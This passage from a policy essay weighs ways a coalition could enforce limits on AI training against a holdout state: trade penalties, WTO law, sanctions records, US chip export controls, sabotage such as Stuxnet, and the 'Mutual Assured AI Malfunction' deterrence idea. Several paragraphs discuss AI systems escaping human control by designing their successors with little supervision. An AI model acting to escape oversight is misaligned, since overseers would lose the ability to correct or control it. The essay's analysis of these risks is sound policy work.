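| Group | Share of world GDP | Value of staying outside, as a share of its GDP | Joins when the coalition reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 20% | – | – |
| Group A | 13% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Group B | 12% | 1.5% | 30% |
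| Group C | 12% | 2% | 40% |
| Superpowers | 43% | 4% | 80% |

Group A joins at once and brings the coalition to 33 per cent of world GDP. That is enough for B to join, which raises the share to 45 per cent, and then for C, which raises it to 57. The coalition stops growing there, just short of what State H requires. If one hesitant country with 5 per cent of world GDP dropped out of group A, B would never join, and the coalition would stop at 28 per cent instead of 57.

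Real trade is much less evenly spread. The United States has about a quarter of world GDP but buys roughly four-fifths of Mexico's exports. If H depended that heavily on the founders, exclusion would cost it 4 per cent of GDP and it would join immediately. In other cases, the formula probably overstates a small coalition's power, because H could sell many of its goods elsewhere.

A treaty could set its threshold for taking effect at 60 per cent. It would then be strong enough to bring in State H from the first day, but it might never take effect.

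### What an AI coalition could withhold

The MIRI draft would deny non-parties AI chips, the equipment for making them and unsupervised remote use of the coalition's computers. The MIRI Technical Governance Team also suggests banning imports of AI services from non-parties. Members' citizens and companies could not fund, teach or equip banned research anywhere, so a professor could not avoid the rules by supervising a laboratory in a holdout state.

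Chips are the easiest of these to withhold because so few companies can make them. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, American companies, above all Nvidia, design most AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all of them in a couple of plants. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the smallest circuits. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron dominate the market for the fast memory the chips need. China is trying to reproduce each step but has made slow progress.

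Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea together produce less than 4 per cent of world GDP, so a coalition's share of GDP can greatly understate its power over chips. They would still find it hard to act against the United States, which designs the chips and supplies essential parts for ASML's machines. Taiwan's role is also delicate because China, one of the two founders MIRI proposes, claims the island.

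A chip ban works much better on a country that hasn't bought its chips yet. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects a holdout's stock to shrink as chips wear out and become obsolete, but this could take a long time. If 5 per cent of State H's chips failed each year, it would have about 38,700 left after five years. The remaining chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in 18 hours, compared with 14 hours for the full stock today.

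Banning imports of H's AI services would achieve little if H sold none abroad. Nordhaus noticed a similar weakness in tariffs based on a product's carbon content. The United States exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity, so such a tariff would barely affect its coal-fired power stations. He therefore preferred a tariff on all goods. To put 5 per cent of H's GDP at stake, an AI coalition might have to restrict trade in cars or clothing. It could not single out goods designed with forbidden AI, because a new drug or engine part would carry no trace of the model, just as circuit boards carried no trace of the CFCs used to clean them.

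Trade rules become much weaker if State H expects a decisive advantage from superintelligence. Suppose its leaders think they have a one-in-ten chance of building a system that would double the country's GDP. Staying outside is then worth 10 per cent of GDP on average, twice the cost of complete exclusion, so no coalition is large enough to change their minds. With these figures, trade penalties stop working once the leaders put the chance above one in twenty. Leaders who also feared losing control of the system would value the gamble less, so evidence of that danger could make the same penalty more effective.

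### World trade law

If State H belongs to the WTO, it has rights that the coalition's treaty cannot remove without H's consent. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods, requires members to treat one another's products equally and generally forbids bans on imports or exports. A coalition that cut off trade with H would need an exception to these rules.

Article XX of GATT allows measures necessary to protect human life or health if they don't discriminate unjustifiably between countries in the same situation. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body, its highest court, ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles as the United States did. American officials had applied the ban rigidly and negotiated seriously with only some of the countries affected. The court accepted a more flexible version in 2001.

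An AI coalition would therefore be in a stronger position if it had first made H a genuine offer. It could also copy the Montreal clause that lets countries outside the treaty keep trading if they comply with its rules. H could then accept monitoring and buy chips without joining a treaty run by Washington and Beijing.

The security exception in Article XXI allows a WTO member to take action that it "considers necessary" for its essential security in certain situations, including war or another "emergency in international relations". Some governments argued that nobody else could review such a decision, but in 2019 a WTO panel held that panels could check whether an emergency existed. The case concerned Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit, and the panel found that there was an emergency. In 2022 other panels found no emergency to justify American tariffs on steel and aluminium.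 The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no judges left because Washington had blocked new appointments, so the rulings never took effect.

A coalition could argue that a race to superintelligence is an emergency, but that argument would be harder to defend for a rule that lasted decades and covered countries with no AI programme. Article XXI also protects measures a member takes to carry out its duties under the UN Charter, so a binding Security Council resolution would help, though any permanent member could veto it.

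Nordhaus recommends changing trade law openly instead of stretching its exceptions. However, every WTO member must accept an amendment to GATT's basic equal-treatment rule, so State H could block it. A waiver formally requires the approval of only three-quarters of the members. They granted one in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, whose participants trade rough diamonds only with each other to keep out stones that finance rebel armies. Nobody has challenged the Montreal Protocol's trade ban at the WTO, probably because almost every country joined.

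### Protecting those already ahead

A trade club can be lawful and still favour the countries that were ahead when it began, as India complained the NPT did. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, eventually required all members to give up the same chemicals.

The MIRI draft is closer to the NPT in this respect. It would stop the training of more powerful systems but let people keep using existing ones. American and Chinese companies could therefore keep models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, while State H could not lawfully train its own. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead as a drawback of their plan, since the leading companies would have to stop while ahead. H would probably fall less far behind than in an unrestricted race, but it would do better still under a treaty that made the founders give up or share their largest models.

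Barrett doubts that countries would accept blunt trade restrictions as legitimate if the agreement behind them was unfair, and he thinks a trade war could result. He recalls that when Britain took climate change to the UN Security Council, many countries without a seat there were angry that a few powers might decide the matter for them.

He also argues that trade penalties must apply to members that break the rules as well as to outsiders, because otherwise a country could join just to escape them. For an AI treaty, this would mean cutting off chip trade with the United States or China if either exceeded the limit, but under the MIRI draft either country could apparently veto that penalty.

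## Sanctions and export controls

Sanctions single out one state, unlike automatic trade rules, and usually come with a demand. A coalition might freeze the money State H keeps abroad until H lets inspectors into its data centre. Export controls restrict the sale of particular goods, such as chips. Governments can use them as a sanction or to keep the goods away from a rival.

*Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) describes a steep rise in the number of sanctions programmes in force worldwide, from about 200 a decade earlier. Researchers disagree about how often sanctions change what a government does, with estimates ranging from 4 to 56 per cent of cases.

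### How often sanctions succeed

The best-known estimate comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), who studied 174 episodes between 1914 and 2000 and made 204 observations, because some episodes had several targets or goals. They scored each observation from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted, and again on how much the sanctions contributed. They then multiplied the two scores and counted a product of 9 or more as a success. A partial concession (3) with a modest contribution from sanctions (3) was therefore a success, but a complete concession (4) in which sanctions played only a minor part (2) scored 8 and was a failure.

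By this measure, sanctions succeeded in 70 of the 204 observations, or 34 per cent. The rate was 51 per cent for modest goals, such as freeing a political prisoner, but only about 30 per cent when the aim was to weaken a country's military or force another major change of policy. Making State H give up its AI programme would be a major change of policy.

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, thought even a one-third success rate was far too high. He rechecked the 40 successes in an earlier edition of the same study, which covered 115 cases. He counted a case as a success only if the target had conceded a significant part of the demands, the sanctions or the threat of them had come first, and nothing else explained the concession better. Five cases met these criteria. He judged that force had decided 18 others, such as the Indian army's four-day conquest of the princely state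 of Hyderabad in 1948. Of the rest, he classed eight as cases where the target had made no real concession, six as ordinary trade disputes, and three as unclear.

Pape rechecked only the claimed successes, so his recount could lower the success rate but not raise it. He also asked whether sanctions work without force, while Hufbauer and colleagues reply that sanctions are often a necessary part of a wider campaign. The argument continued in a later exchange that included *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. A coalition that hopes to avoid bombing State H should worry more about Pape's figure, because he tried to measure what sanctions achieve alone.

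*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers a larger set of 1,412 cases, including 567 in which governments threatened sanctions but never imposed them. The target gave in, at least partly, in 27 per cent of all cases. The rate rises to 41 per cent if negotiated settlements count, and to 56 per cent if cases without a known outcome are also left out. However, the sanctioning country may have made concessions too in a settlement. And 48 per cent of the cases are trade disputes, which Pape excludes. Concessions on matters such as beef tariffs are a poor guide to how a government would respond to sanctions if it expected superintelligence to make it supreme.

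| Study | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 204 observations, 1914–2000 | The goal is at least partly achieved, and sanctions contribute at least modestly | 34% |
| Pape | 115 cases, 1914–1990 | The target makes a significant concession that nothing else explains better | 4% |
| Morgan and colleagues, strict definition | 1,412 cases, 1945–2005, including bare threats | The target gives in partly or completely | 27% |
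| Morgan and colleagues, loose definition | The 1,024 of those cases with a known outcome | The target gives in, or the two sides negotiate a settlement | 56% |

### Threats and selection

Imposed sanctions look weak partly because the governments most afraid of them give in earlier. Suppose 100 governments would like to start a forbidden programme. Fifty depend so heavily on trade with the coalition that they never begin. Twenty begin but stop when the coalition threatens them. The other 30 carry on, the coalition imposes sanctions, and three give in. Counting only imposed sanctions gives 3 successes in 30, or 10 per cent. Including threats gives 23 in 50, or 46 per cent. Including the governments that never began, the policy has prevented or stopped 73 of the 100 programmes.

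Morgan and colleagues' data show the same pattern, though less clearly. On the loose definition, 262 of the 567 cases that ended without sanctions were successes (46 per cent), compared with 314 of the 845 in which governments imposed them (37 per cent). This comparison overstates how often threats work, because threats that failed and led to sanctions are counted among the 845. If every imposed sanction had followed a threat, only 262 of 1,412 threats, or 19 per cent, would have worked by themselves.

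Some governments give in before anyone threatens them, so lists of threats leave them out. The political scientist Nicholas Miller looked for such cases in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made the threat of American sanctions for seeking nuclear weapons more credible. Miller found that since then sanctions had not halted nuclear weapons programmes already under way, but had deterred other states from starting them. The states that went ahead were mostly isolated regimes with little to lose, so the sanctions that Washington did impose usually failed.

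It is hard to be sure how much of this was due to sanctions. A reviewer for ISSF, an academic forum on international security, pointed out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, began restricting sales of nuclear technology at about the same time. Some states may have held back because they could not buy what they needed.

If AI follows the same pattern, the threat of sanctions will mostly restrain countries that depend on the coalition and have not yet bought their chips, so it may come too late for State H.

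### North Korea

North Korea was already poor, isolated and almost cut off from American trade when its nuclear programme became a crisis. In September 2005 the US Treasury accused Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, of laundering money for the regime, and Macau's authorities froze about $25 million. Other banks then avoided North Korean business. The regime boycotted nuclear talks and tested its first bomb in October 2006. Washington arranged the return of the money in 2007, and North Korea shut down its main reactor at Yongbyon. But the two sides could not agree on inspections, and North Korea tested another bomb in 2009.

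The UN Security Council first banned trade with North Korea in major weapons and nuclear goods, along with sales of luxuries to the elite. It added penalties after later weapons tests, but did not target the wider economy until 2016. By the end of 2017, after the sixth nuclear test, it had banned exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, limited imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year, and told other countries to send North Korean workers home. North Korea's official exports fell by about 86 per cent in 2018, and South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's economy shrank by about 4 per cent.

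These sanctions did hurt North Korea. In Hanoi in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle Yongbyon if the United States lifted the main ones. President Trump wanted him to give up much more, and the talks collapsed. North Korea kept building weapons, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that it had about 50 warheads.

Enforcement weakened in the meantime. Russia began buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, and in March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that reported violations. In February 2025, according to the FBI, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from one exchange, roughly six times the country's official exports in 2018. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions lasted more than 13 years on average when another major power helped the target, compared with less than six when none did.

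The UN Security Council imposed its toughest sanctions on North Korea 11 years after the country's first nuclear test. By then, North Korea already had the weapons that the sanctions were meant to make it give up. Tougher sanctions might have worked better if imposed earlier, but China feared a collapse on its border and would probably have blocked them.

### Iran

Sanctions achieved more against Iran, which exported oil and had much more trade to lose. The Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, yet Iran went from a few hundred uranium-enrichment centrifuges to about 19,000 by 2013. The most painful measures came in 2012, when the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States threatened to cut off foreign banks that handled payments for it. Iran's oil exports roughly halved and its currency collapsed. In June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani,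 who had promised to seek relief.

In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran agreed to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges, keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and accept close inspection. American officials estimated that the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year. The United States also gave up its earlier demand that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether.

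*Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, treats the deal as a success for financial sanctions. Pape might have hesitated to agree, because Israel and the United States had also hinted at military action. But those hints went back years, while serious talks began soon after the oil sanctions, so the sanctions probably mattered more.

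The nuclear deal with Iran failed over sanctions relief. Many European banks stayed away from Iran even after the main sanctions ended in January 2016, because they feared breaking the remaining American ones. In May 2018 President Trump left the deal and restored the American sanctions that had been lifted, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. Iran kept to the limits for about another year and then began to exceed them. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent normally used in weapons.

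Miller (2019) recommends prompt and substantial sanctions relief, with government export credits and clear rules about which business is legal. He also suggests that governments settle the nuclear question separately, so that relief doesn't have to wait for agreement on every other dispute. State H would want similar promises, but it would have reason to doubt them because one American president cancelled another's.

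The 2015 deal addressed the veto problem that had troubled Baruch in an unusual way. If a participant complained that Iran was in serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief, but not the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites. A resolution to continue the relief won four of the Council's 15 votes, and the sanctions returned at the end of September.

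The restored UN sanctions include an arms embargo, asset freezes and a ban on enrichment, and the European Union restored its own oil and banking sanctions. Russia and China say the snapback was legally void. China was buying about nine-tenths of Iran's exported oil in 2025, so its refusal to recognize the sanctions matters more than the Council's vote. By the end of that year, the Iranian rial had fallen to about 1.4 million to the dollar, and protests over prices had begun in Tehran. A coalition seeking limits on AI could copy the snapback to avoid a veto, but it would still need the target's main customers to cooperate.

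### American chip controls on China

The closest test of sanctions on AI is the American effort to keep advanced chips from China. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of the fastest AI chips and the equipment used to make them. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so the US can stop Taiwan's TSMC from supplying Chinese customers. Japan and the Netherlands later restricted exports of their own chip-making equipment.

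Nvidia responded by designing chips that fell just within the limits. The H800 was an H100 with slower connections to other chips, and American officials banned it a year later. Nvidia then sold China the H20, which has about 15 per cent of the H100's computing speed.

Policy has changed direction several times since. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a "diffusion rule" that would have limited chip sales to most of the world. *Between Power and Promise*, from the University of California research institute IGCC, attributes the rule's repeal to industry lobbying. The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, then allowed them that summer in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump promised to allow sales of the H200, which computes about as fast as the H100 and has more memory. According to CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), two policies put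 this promise into effect in exchange for 25 per cent of the proceeds. In early September 2026, according to CNAS, Washington still had to decide whether and how to restrict China's access to the most advanced chips.

The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers. CNAS says they have left China short of computing power, and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls. The controls did not stop DeepSeek from training its V3 model above the MIRI draft's limit. The training took about two months on 2,048 H800 chips, which were legal to sell to China until October 2023.

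Smugglers have supplied some of the missing chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000, nearly three times State H's stock. On 8 December 2025, American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network smuggling H100s and H200s, and Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China.

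Some Chinese companies also get round the controls by renting chips in foreign data centres, and others by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. CNAS accuses Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission. Huawei also designs its own AI chips, though an American official told Congress in June 2025 that it could make no more than 200,000 that year. Janet Egan and Michelle Nie of CNAS therefore want tighter limits on chip-making equipment, which would restrict China's production for years.

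These controls serve American national advantage, not a shared safety treaty. American companies continue to train larger models, and China cannot end the controls by agreeing to stop training its own. Pape would call the controls a strategic embargo, meant to delay a rival's progress, rather than a sanction, because they come with no demand. They therefore offer evidence about how well governments can deny chips to a country, but almost none about whether governments can persuade that country to accept limits.

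State H would be easier to cut off than China because it is much smaller and cannot make its own chips. A coalition that included China would also remove H's most likely alternative supplier. But the coalition's members would have to stop using chip sales as a bargaining tool, or H would reasonably conclude that the danger was negotiable.

### Sanctions without a UN mandate

Under Article 41 of the UN Charter, the Security Council can order every member state to impose sanctions. A coalition that cannot get such an order can still stop aid, refuse visas and end trade that no treaty protects. Lawyers call these unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that an American trade embargo on Nicaragua had not broken the customary rule against intervention, but had broken a treaty of friendship between the two countries.

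A state may take measures that would normally be illegal, such as suspending a trade treaty or seizing a central bank's reserves, as countermeasures against another state that has wronged it. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions in 2001. The injured state must first ask the other to comply and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights before doing so. Its response must not involve force, must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and must end when the other state complies.

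State H has not joined the treaty, so training a large model does not wrong the coalition in this sense. The coalition could argue that H has broken its general duty to prevent serious harm to other countries from its territory, but that argument would be hard to make while experts disagree about the danger. The Commission also left open whether states that are not directly injured may take countermeasures. Countermeasures would be much easier to justify against a party that broke the treaty.

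Secondary sanctions, which punish foreign companies for dealing with the target, are more contentious. The European Union has forbidden its companies to obey certain American sanctions since 1996, and many developing countries regard all sanctions without a UN mandate as illegal. Hufbauer and colleagues wrote in 2007 that American attempts to coerce allies in this way had never been effective. But in 2012, the American threat to penalize foreign banks helped to halve Iran's oil exports.

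### Harm to civilians

As Pape points out, rulers can often shift the harm of sanctions onto people with less power. The UN embargo on Iraq, which began in 1990, left much of the population dependent on government rations while Saddam Hussein stayed in office. A 1999 survey suggested that about half a million more young children had died than if earlier trends had continued. Researchers later concluded that the Iraqi government had manipulated the survey, and other surveys found no such rise. The estimate is almost certainly wrong, although the hardship was real.

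In a broader estimate published in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2025, Francisco Rodríguez, Silvio Rendón and Mark Weisbrot associated sanctions imposed without the UN with about 564,000 deaths a year. They tried to account for governments often sanctioning countries already in crisis, but the effects of sanctions are hard to separate completely from those of the crises. Exemptions for food and medicine help less than they should, because banks may refuse even legal payments. Iranian patients have struggled to get some imported drugs for this reason.

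A coalition could spare most civilians if it only denied State H chips and froze its leaders' money. But narrower measures seem to work less often. CNAS puts the success rate at about 40 per cent for conventional trade and financial sanctions and about 20 per cent for most targeted ones. A coalition would find it easier to justify a general embargo if H was close to building something that could kill everyone, but by then an embargo would probably be too slow.

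### Conditions for success, and the time they take

Sanctions have a better chance if the coalition asks for something modest. It might ask State H to admit monitors before asking it to surrender chips. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions succeeded in 46 per cent of cases between countries that were friendly beforehand and 19 per cent between hostile ones. A friendly country has more trade to lose and less fear that a concession will be used against it later.

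A coalition may gain more from working through an international institution than from adding members. Morgan and colleagues did find that, on the strict definition, sanctions by several countries succeeded 51 per cent of the time, against 31 per cent for one country alone. But Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, tested 18 possible causes of success in every combination, using 262,143 statistical models. Only severe costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution consistently predicted success. The number of countries had no consistent effect.

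Members also have to stop the target from trading elsewhere. Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues found in *The Global Sanctions Data Base—Release 4* that Russia's trade with India, China and Turkey had become cheaper, which may have cancelled out the effect of Western sanctions.

In Hufbauer and colleagues' data, successful sanctions cost the target 3.3 per cent of its national income on average, and failures 1.6 per cent. For sanctions seeking major policy changes other than military ones, the figures were 5.5 and 0.7 per cent. In the earlier example, even complete exclusion from trade would cost State H 5 per cent, slightly less than the average for these successes.

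They also advise governments to impose the full penalty at once, because a target that faces slowly rising pressure has time to find new suppliers. Successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average, and failed ones 8.4. This does not prove that speed causes success, since sanctions that fail tend to drag on. Even 4.4 years is far too long to stop a training run, since State H could complete 27 runs of 10^26 FLOP in that time, at 58 days each.

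The Security Council can act quickly when its members agree. It imposed the embargo on Iraq four days after the invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, but Iraqi troops were still in Kuwait when the war to expel them began more than five months later. A coalition could save time by agreeing on penalties in advance and applying them at the first signs of preparation. Sanctions could also hinder a programme that needed years of training runs, replacement chips and foreign engineers, but they could not stop a run that H had already started with chips it owned.

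## Sabotage and the threat of sabotage

If sanctions couldn't stop State H's training run in time, a coalition might try to disrupt it secretly. Sabotage means damaging or disabling a project without openly going to war, through computer systems or agents on the ground. Governments have used it against one another's weapons programmes since at least the Second World War. Some writers now think the threat of sabotage could stop great powers from racing to build superintelligence.

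### Why act in secret

Sabotage often kills fewer people than bombing. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos destroyed the heavy water that Germany was collecting for nuclear research at a plant in Vemork, and nobody died. American bombers attacked the same plant that November and killed about twenty Norwegian civilians. But 18 people died in February 1944 when Norwegian agents sank a ferry carrying the remaining heavy water.

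A secret attack also makes it easier for the victim's government to do nothing, because it can pass off an unexplained failure as an accident. After an open bombing, citizens expect a response. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson argues that enemies sometimes keep each other's secrets. Soviet pilots fought American ones in the Korean War, and Washington kept quiet about it because it did not want pressure for a wider war.

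Cyberattacks may seem even less warlike. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* points out that physical attacks on targets such as pipelines and water plants were harder to carry out than cyberattacks and could signal the start of a wider conflict.

Secrecy is less useful for compelling a state to change course. A government that blames a failure on its own engineers will repair the damage and carry on, because nobody has told it what to stop. The MIRI draft includes cyber sabotage among its protective actions, but requires the attacker to publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. State H would then know how to end the attacks and who was responsible for them.

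### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a malicious computer program that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium-enrichment plant. A security company in Belarus discovered it in June 2010. Two years later David Sanger of the New York Times reported, based on interviews with officials, that the United States and Israel had made it. Neither government has officially admitted this.

The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Stuxnet broke about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, when Natanz had almost 9,000. Iran's president admitted that software had caused trouble in a limited number of machines. But Kim Zetter's history of the operation, *Countdown to Zero Day* (2014), puts Iran's normal centrifuge losses at up to 10 per cent a year, or more than 800 machines, so outsiders cannot easily tell which failures Stuxnet caused.

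They disagree even more about the delay. According to Sanger, Obama administration officials thought the operation had set Iran back by 18 months to two years, but other experts inside and outside the government doubted it. In a 2013 article in the *RUSI Journal*, Ivanka Barzashka argued that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium had grown while Stuxnet was supposedly destroying centrifuges. International inspectors reported that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium compound rose from about 1.8 tonnes to 3.2 tonnes between late 2009 and late 2010. A two-year delay is hard to reconcile with that growth unless Iran would otherwise have expanded much faster.

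Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet, but it may have retaliated with cyberattacks. American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over cyberattacks on 46 companies, mostly banks, between 2011 and 2013. American officials also blamed Iran for an attack in August 2012 that disabled about 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's national oil company. Sanctions had tightened in the same period, so Stuxnet may not have been the main reason. The link is clearer in a case from April 2021, when a power failure damaged Natanz and Iran blamed Israeli sabotage. Two days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, higher than it ever had before.

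Sabotage can also fail without anyone noticing. In 2015 Reuters reported that the United States had tried a similar operation against North Korea but could not reach the isolated computers that ran its nuclear programme.

An attack on the scale of Stuxnet would hardly slow State H. If it disabled one in nine of H's chips, about the share of centrifuges that Iran lost, H would still have more than 44,000. H could reach 10^24 FLOP in 15.6 hours instead of 14, and 10^26 in 65 days instead of 58. But unlike Iran, which could build new centrifuges, H cannot make new chips. Permanent damage to most of its chips would therefore set it back for as long as the coalition kept it from buying more.

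### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that if any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. The rivals might start with covert cyberattacks and end with strikes on data centres. The three think AI projects are so easy to disrupt that the AI superpowers already face this threat.

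Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is named after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, but the two work differently. Under mutual assured destruction, a state deters a nuclear attack because it could still destroy the attacker's cities afterwards. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment. MAIM is closer to deterrence by denial, in which a state persuades its rival that the project will not work. The sabotage has to come before the rival finishes its AI project, which makes it preventive.

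A rival would take this risk only if it had a great deal to lose. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, considers the case in which the United States leads China. If American AI systems began improving their successors, a small lead might grow until Washington could defeat any army or overthrow the Chinese government. If the Americans lost control of the system instead, China would be no better off. Washington could promise not to abuse its power, but nobody could make it keep that promise after it had won.

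The theory also requires rivals to be able to see the project and stop it, to act in time, and to keep the conflict from spreading.

### Seeing the project

Delaney thinks China could monitor American AI development closely, because American companies probably cannot keep out Chinese spies. He also expects even very fast progress to take months or years, which would give China time to notice it.

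It is easier to learn what a rival is building than to predict what it will be able to do. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing could have excellent intelligence about its rivals and still dismiss the danger. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) adds that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at a wide variety of tasks, might not arrive at a single observable moment. Barnett and Scher worry that a state could bring an existing model to a dangerous level of capability with a little extra training, which might give its rivals no warning.

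Barnett and Scher conclude that MAIM can work only if laboratories are secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing their models, but insecure enough for rival governments to spy on and sabotage them. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should therefore not want laboratories to adopt the highest level of cyber security. A government is unlikely to leave its most valuable laboratories poorly defended on purpose. Barnett and Scher offer a better option, which is for rivals to agree to monitor each other. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 did this for armed forces by allowing members to fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory.

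### Stopping it

AI companies currently keep their chips in a fairly small number of large buildings, which are vulnerable to sabotage. A state that expected sabotage could train its models underground or spread the work over many sites. Delaney replies that this would take so much time and money that its rival might catch up. He also suggests that sabotage could succeed without halting the training if it left the other side's generals unsure whether to trust the finished model.

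Frelinger and Mueller (2026), researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare for rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down. Their paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draws on changes that stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. If Washington followed their advice, American AI would be better able to survive an attack, which would weaken China's threat of sabotage, on which MAIM relies.

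Sabotage might also stop working after a few attempts. Barnett and Scher ask whether the victim would close another gap after each attack until none were left. Suppose the first attack works, each successful attack delays the project by six months, and after each success there is an even chance that another attack will work. The expected number of successes is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2, so the attacker gains a year on average. That delay would be too short to replace a treaty, though it might allow enough time to negotiate one.

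### Acting in time

Delaney gives several reasons why China might not stop an American project even if it could. China might expect to catch up, perhaps by stealing the finished model. It might trust its nuclear weapons to protect it, since even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable all of them, and a few dozen surviving warheads could destroy American cities. It might also find no obvious moment to act, because the United States could add computing power gradually, without taking any single alarming step.

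States have held back in comparable situations. In 1963 the Kennedy administration considered ways of stopping China's nuclear programme, including sabotage and air strikes, and sounded out Moscow about taking action. Nikita Khrushchev was not interested, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

Hendrycks and Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers. They reject the view that governments lack the foresight to act, and expect national security officials to understand what is at stake. They see the greatest danger when AI systems start designing their successors with little human supervision, because then perhaps no state could control the result. Even the leading country's allies would have reason to worry. This is a good argument that governments ought to act, but whether they would depends on how many officials believe that AI could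 escape human control before it happens, and in late 2026 many still did not.

Delaney argues that unclear limits can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would ever shoot. Similarly, the United States might hold back because it couldn't tell how far it could safely go. He adds that strategic thinking can change quickly, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s.

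### Limiting escalation

A government might respond to sabotage by escalating. Delaney warns that AI data centres are so closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces that its government could take an attack on them as the start of a much larger one. American leaders might also think that giving in to a Chinese threat would be weak, or assume that China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" and then done little.

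He thinks China could reduce these risks by starting with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, and leaving time to negotiate before doing anything more serious. It could also offer to limit its own AI in return. If it attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own, Washington would have little reason to stop. Companies could build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

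But gradual escalation conflicts with the need to act in time. If each step lasts a month, an attacker that takes five steps needs at least five months' warning. The faster AI improves, the more of the mild steps the attacker has to skip, and the more its first visible act will look like war.

### How likely is it to work?

Delaney puts the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power to an American superintelligence at 70 per cent. If it did, he puts the chance that it would attack hard enough to delay American AI by at least six months at 60 per cent. If it attacked, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying the three gives

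0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25,

or about one in four. These are one researcher's guesses. Raising each by ten percentage points gives 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten gives 15. The method may also underestimate MAIM, because the second guess requires China to carry out attacks. If Washington slowed down merely because it feared sabotage, MAIM would have worked without any.

Whether MAIM is desirable is a separate question from whether it would work. Delaney compares three outcomes: a war that turns nuclear, a long joint slowdown, and an uninterrupted American race. Suppose the race has a 50 per cent chance of producing a superintelligence that people can control, the slowdown has an 80 per cent chance, and nuclear war is as bad as losing control. MAIM is then the better choice if its chance of leading to nuclear war is below 37.5 per cent. For someone who thinks a future shared with China is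 worth only 70 per cent of an American-led one, that limit falls to about 11 per cent. People who agree about the dangers of AI can therefore disagree about MAIM because they place different values on a future shared with China.

### A think tank's proposal and its headlines

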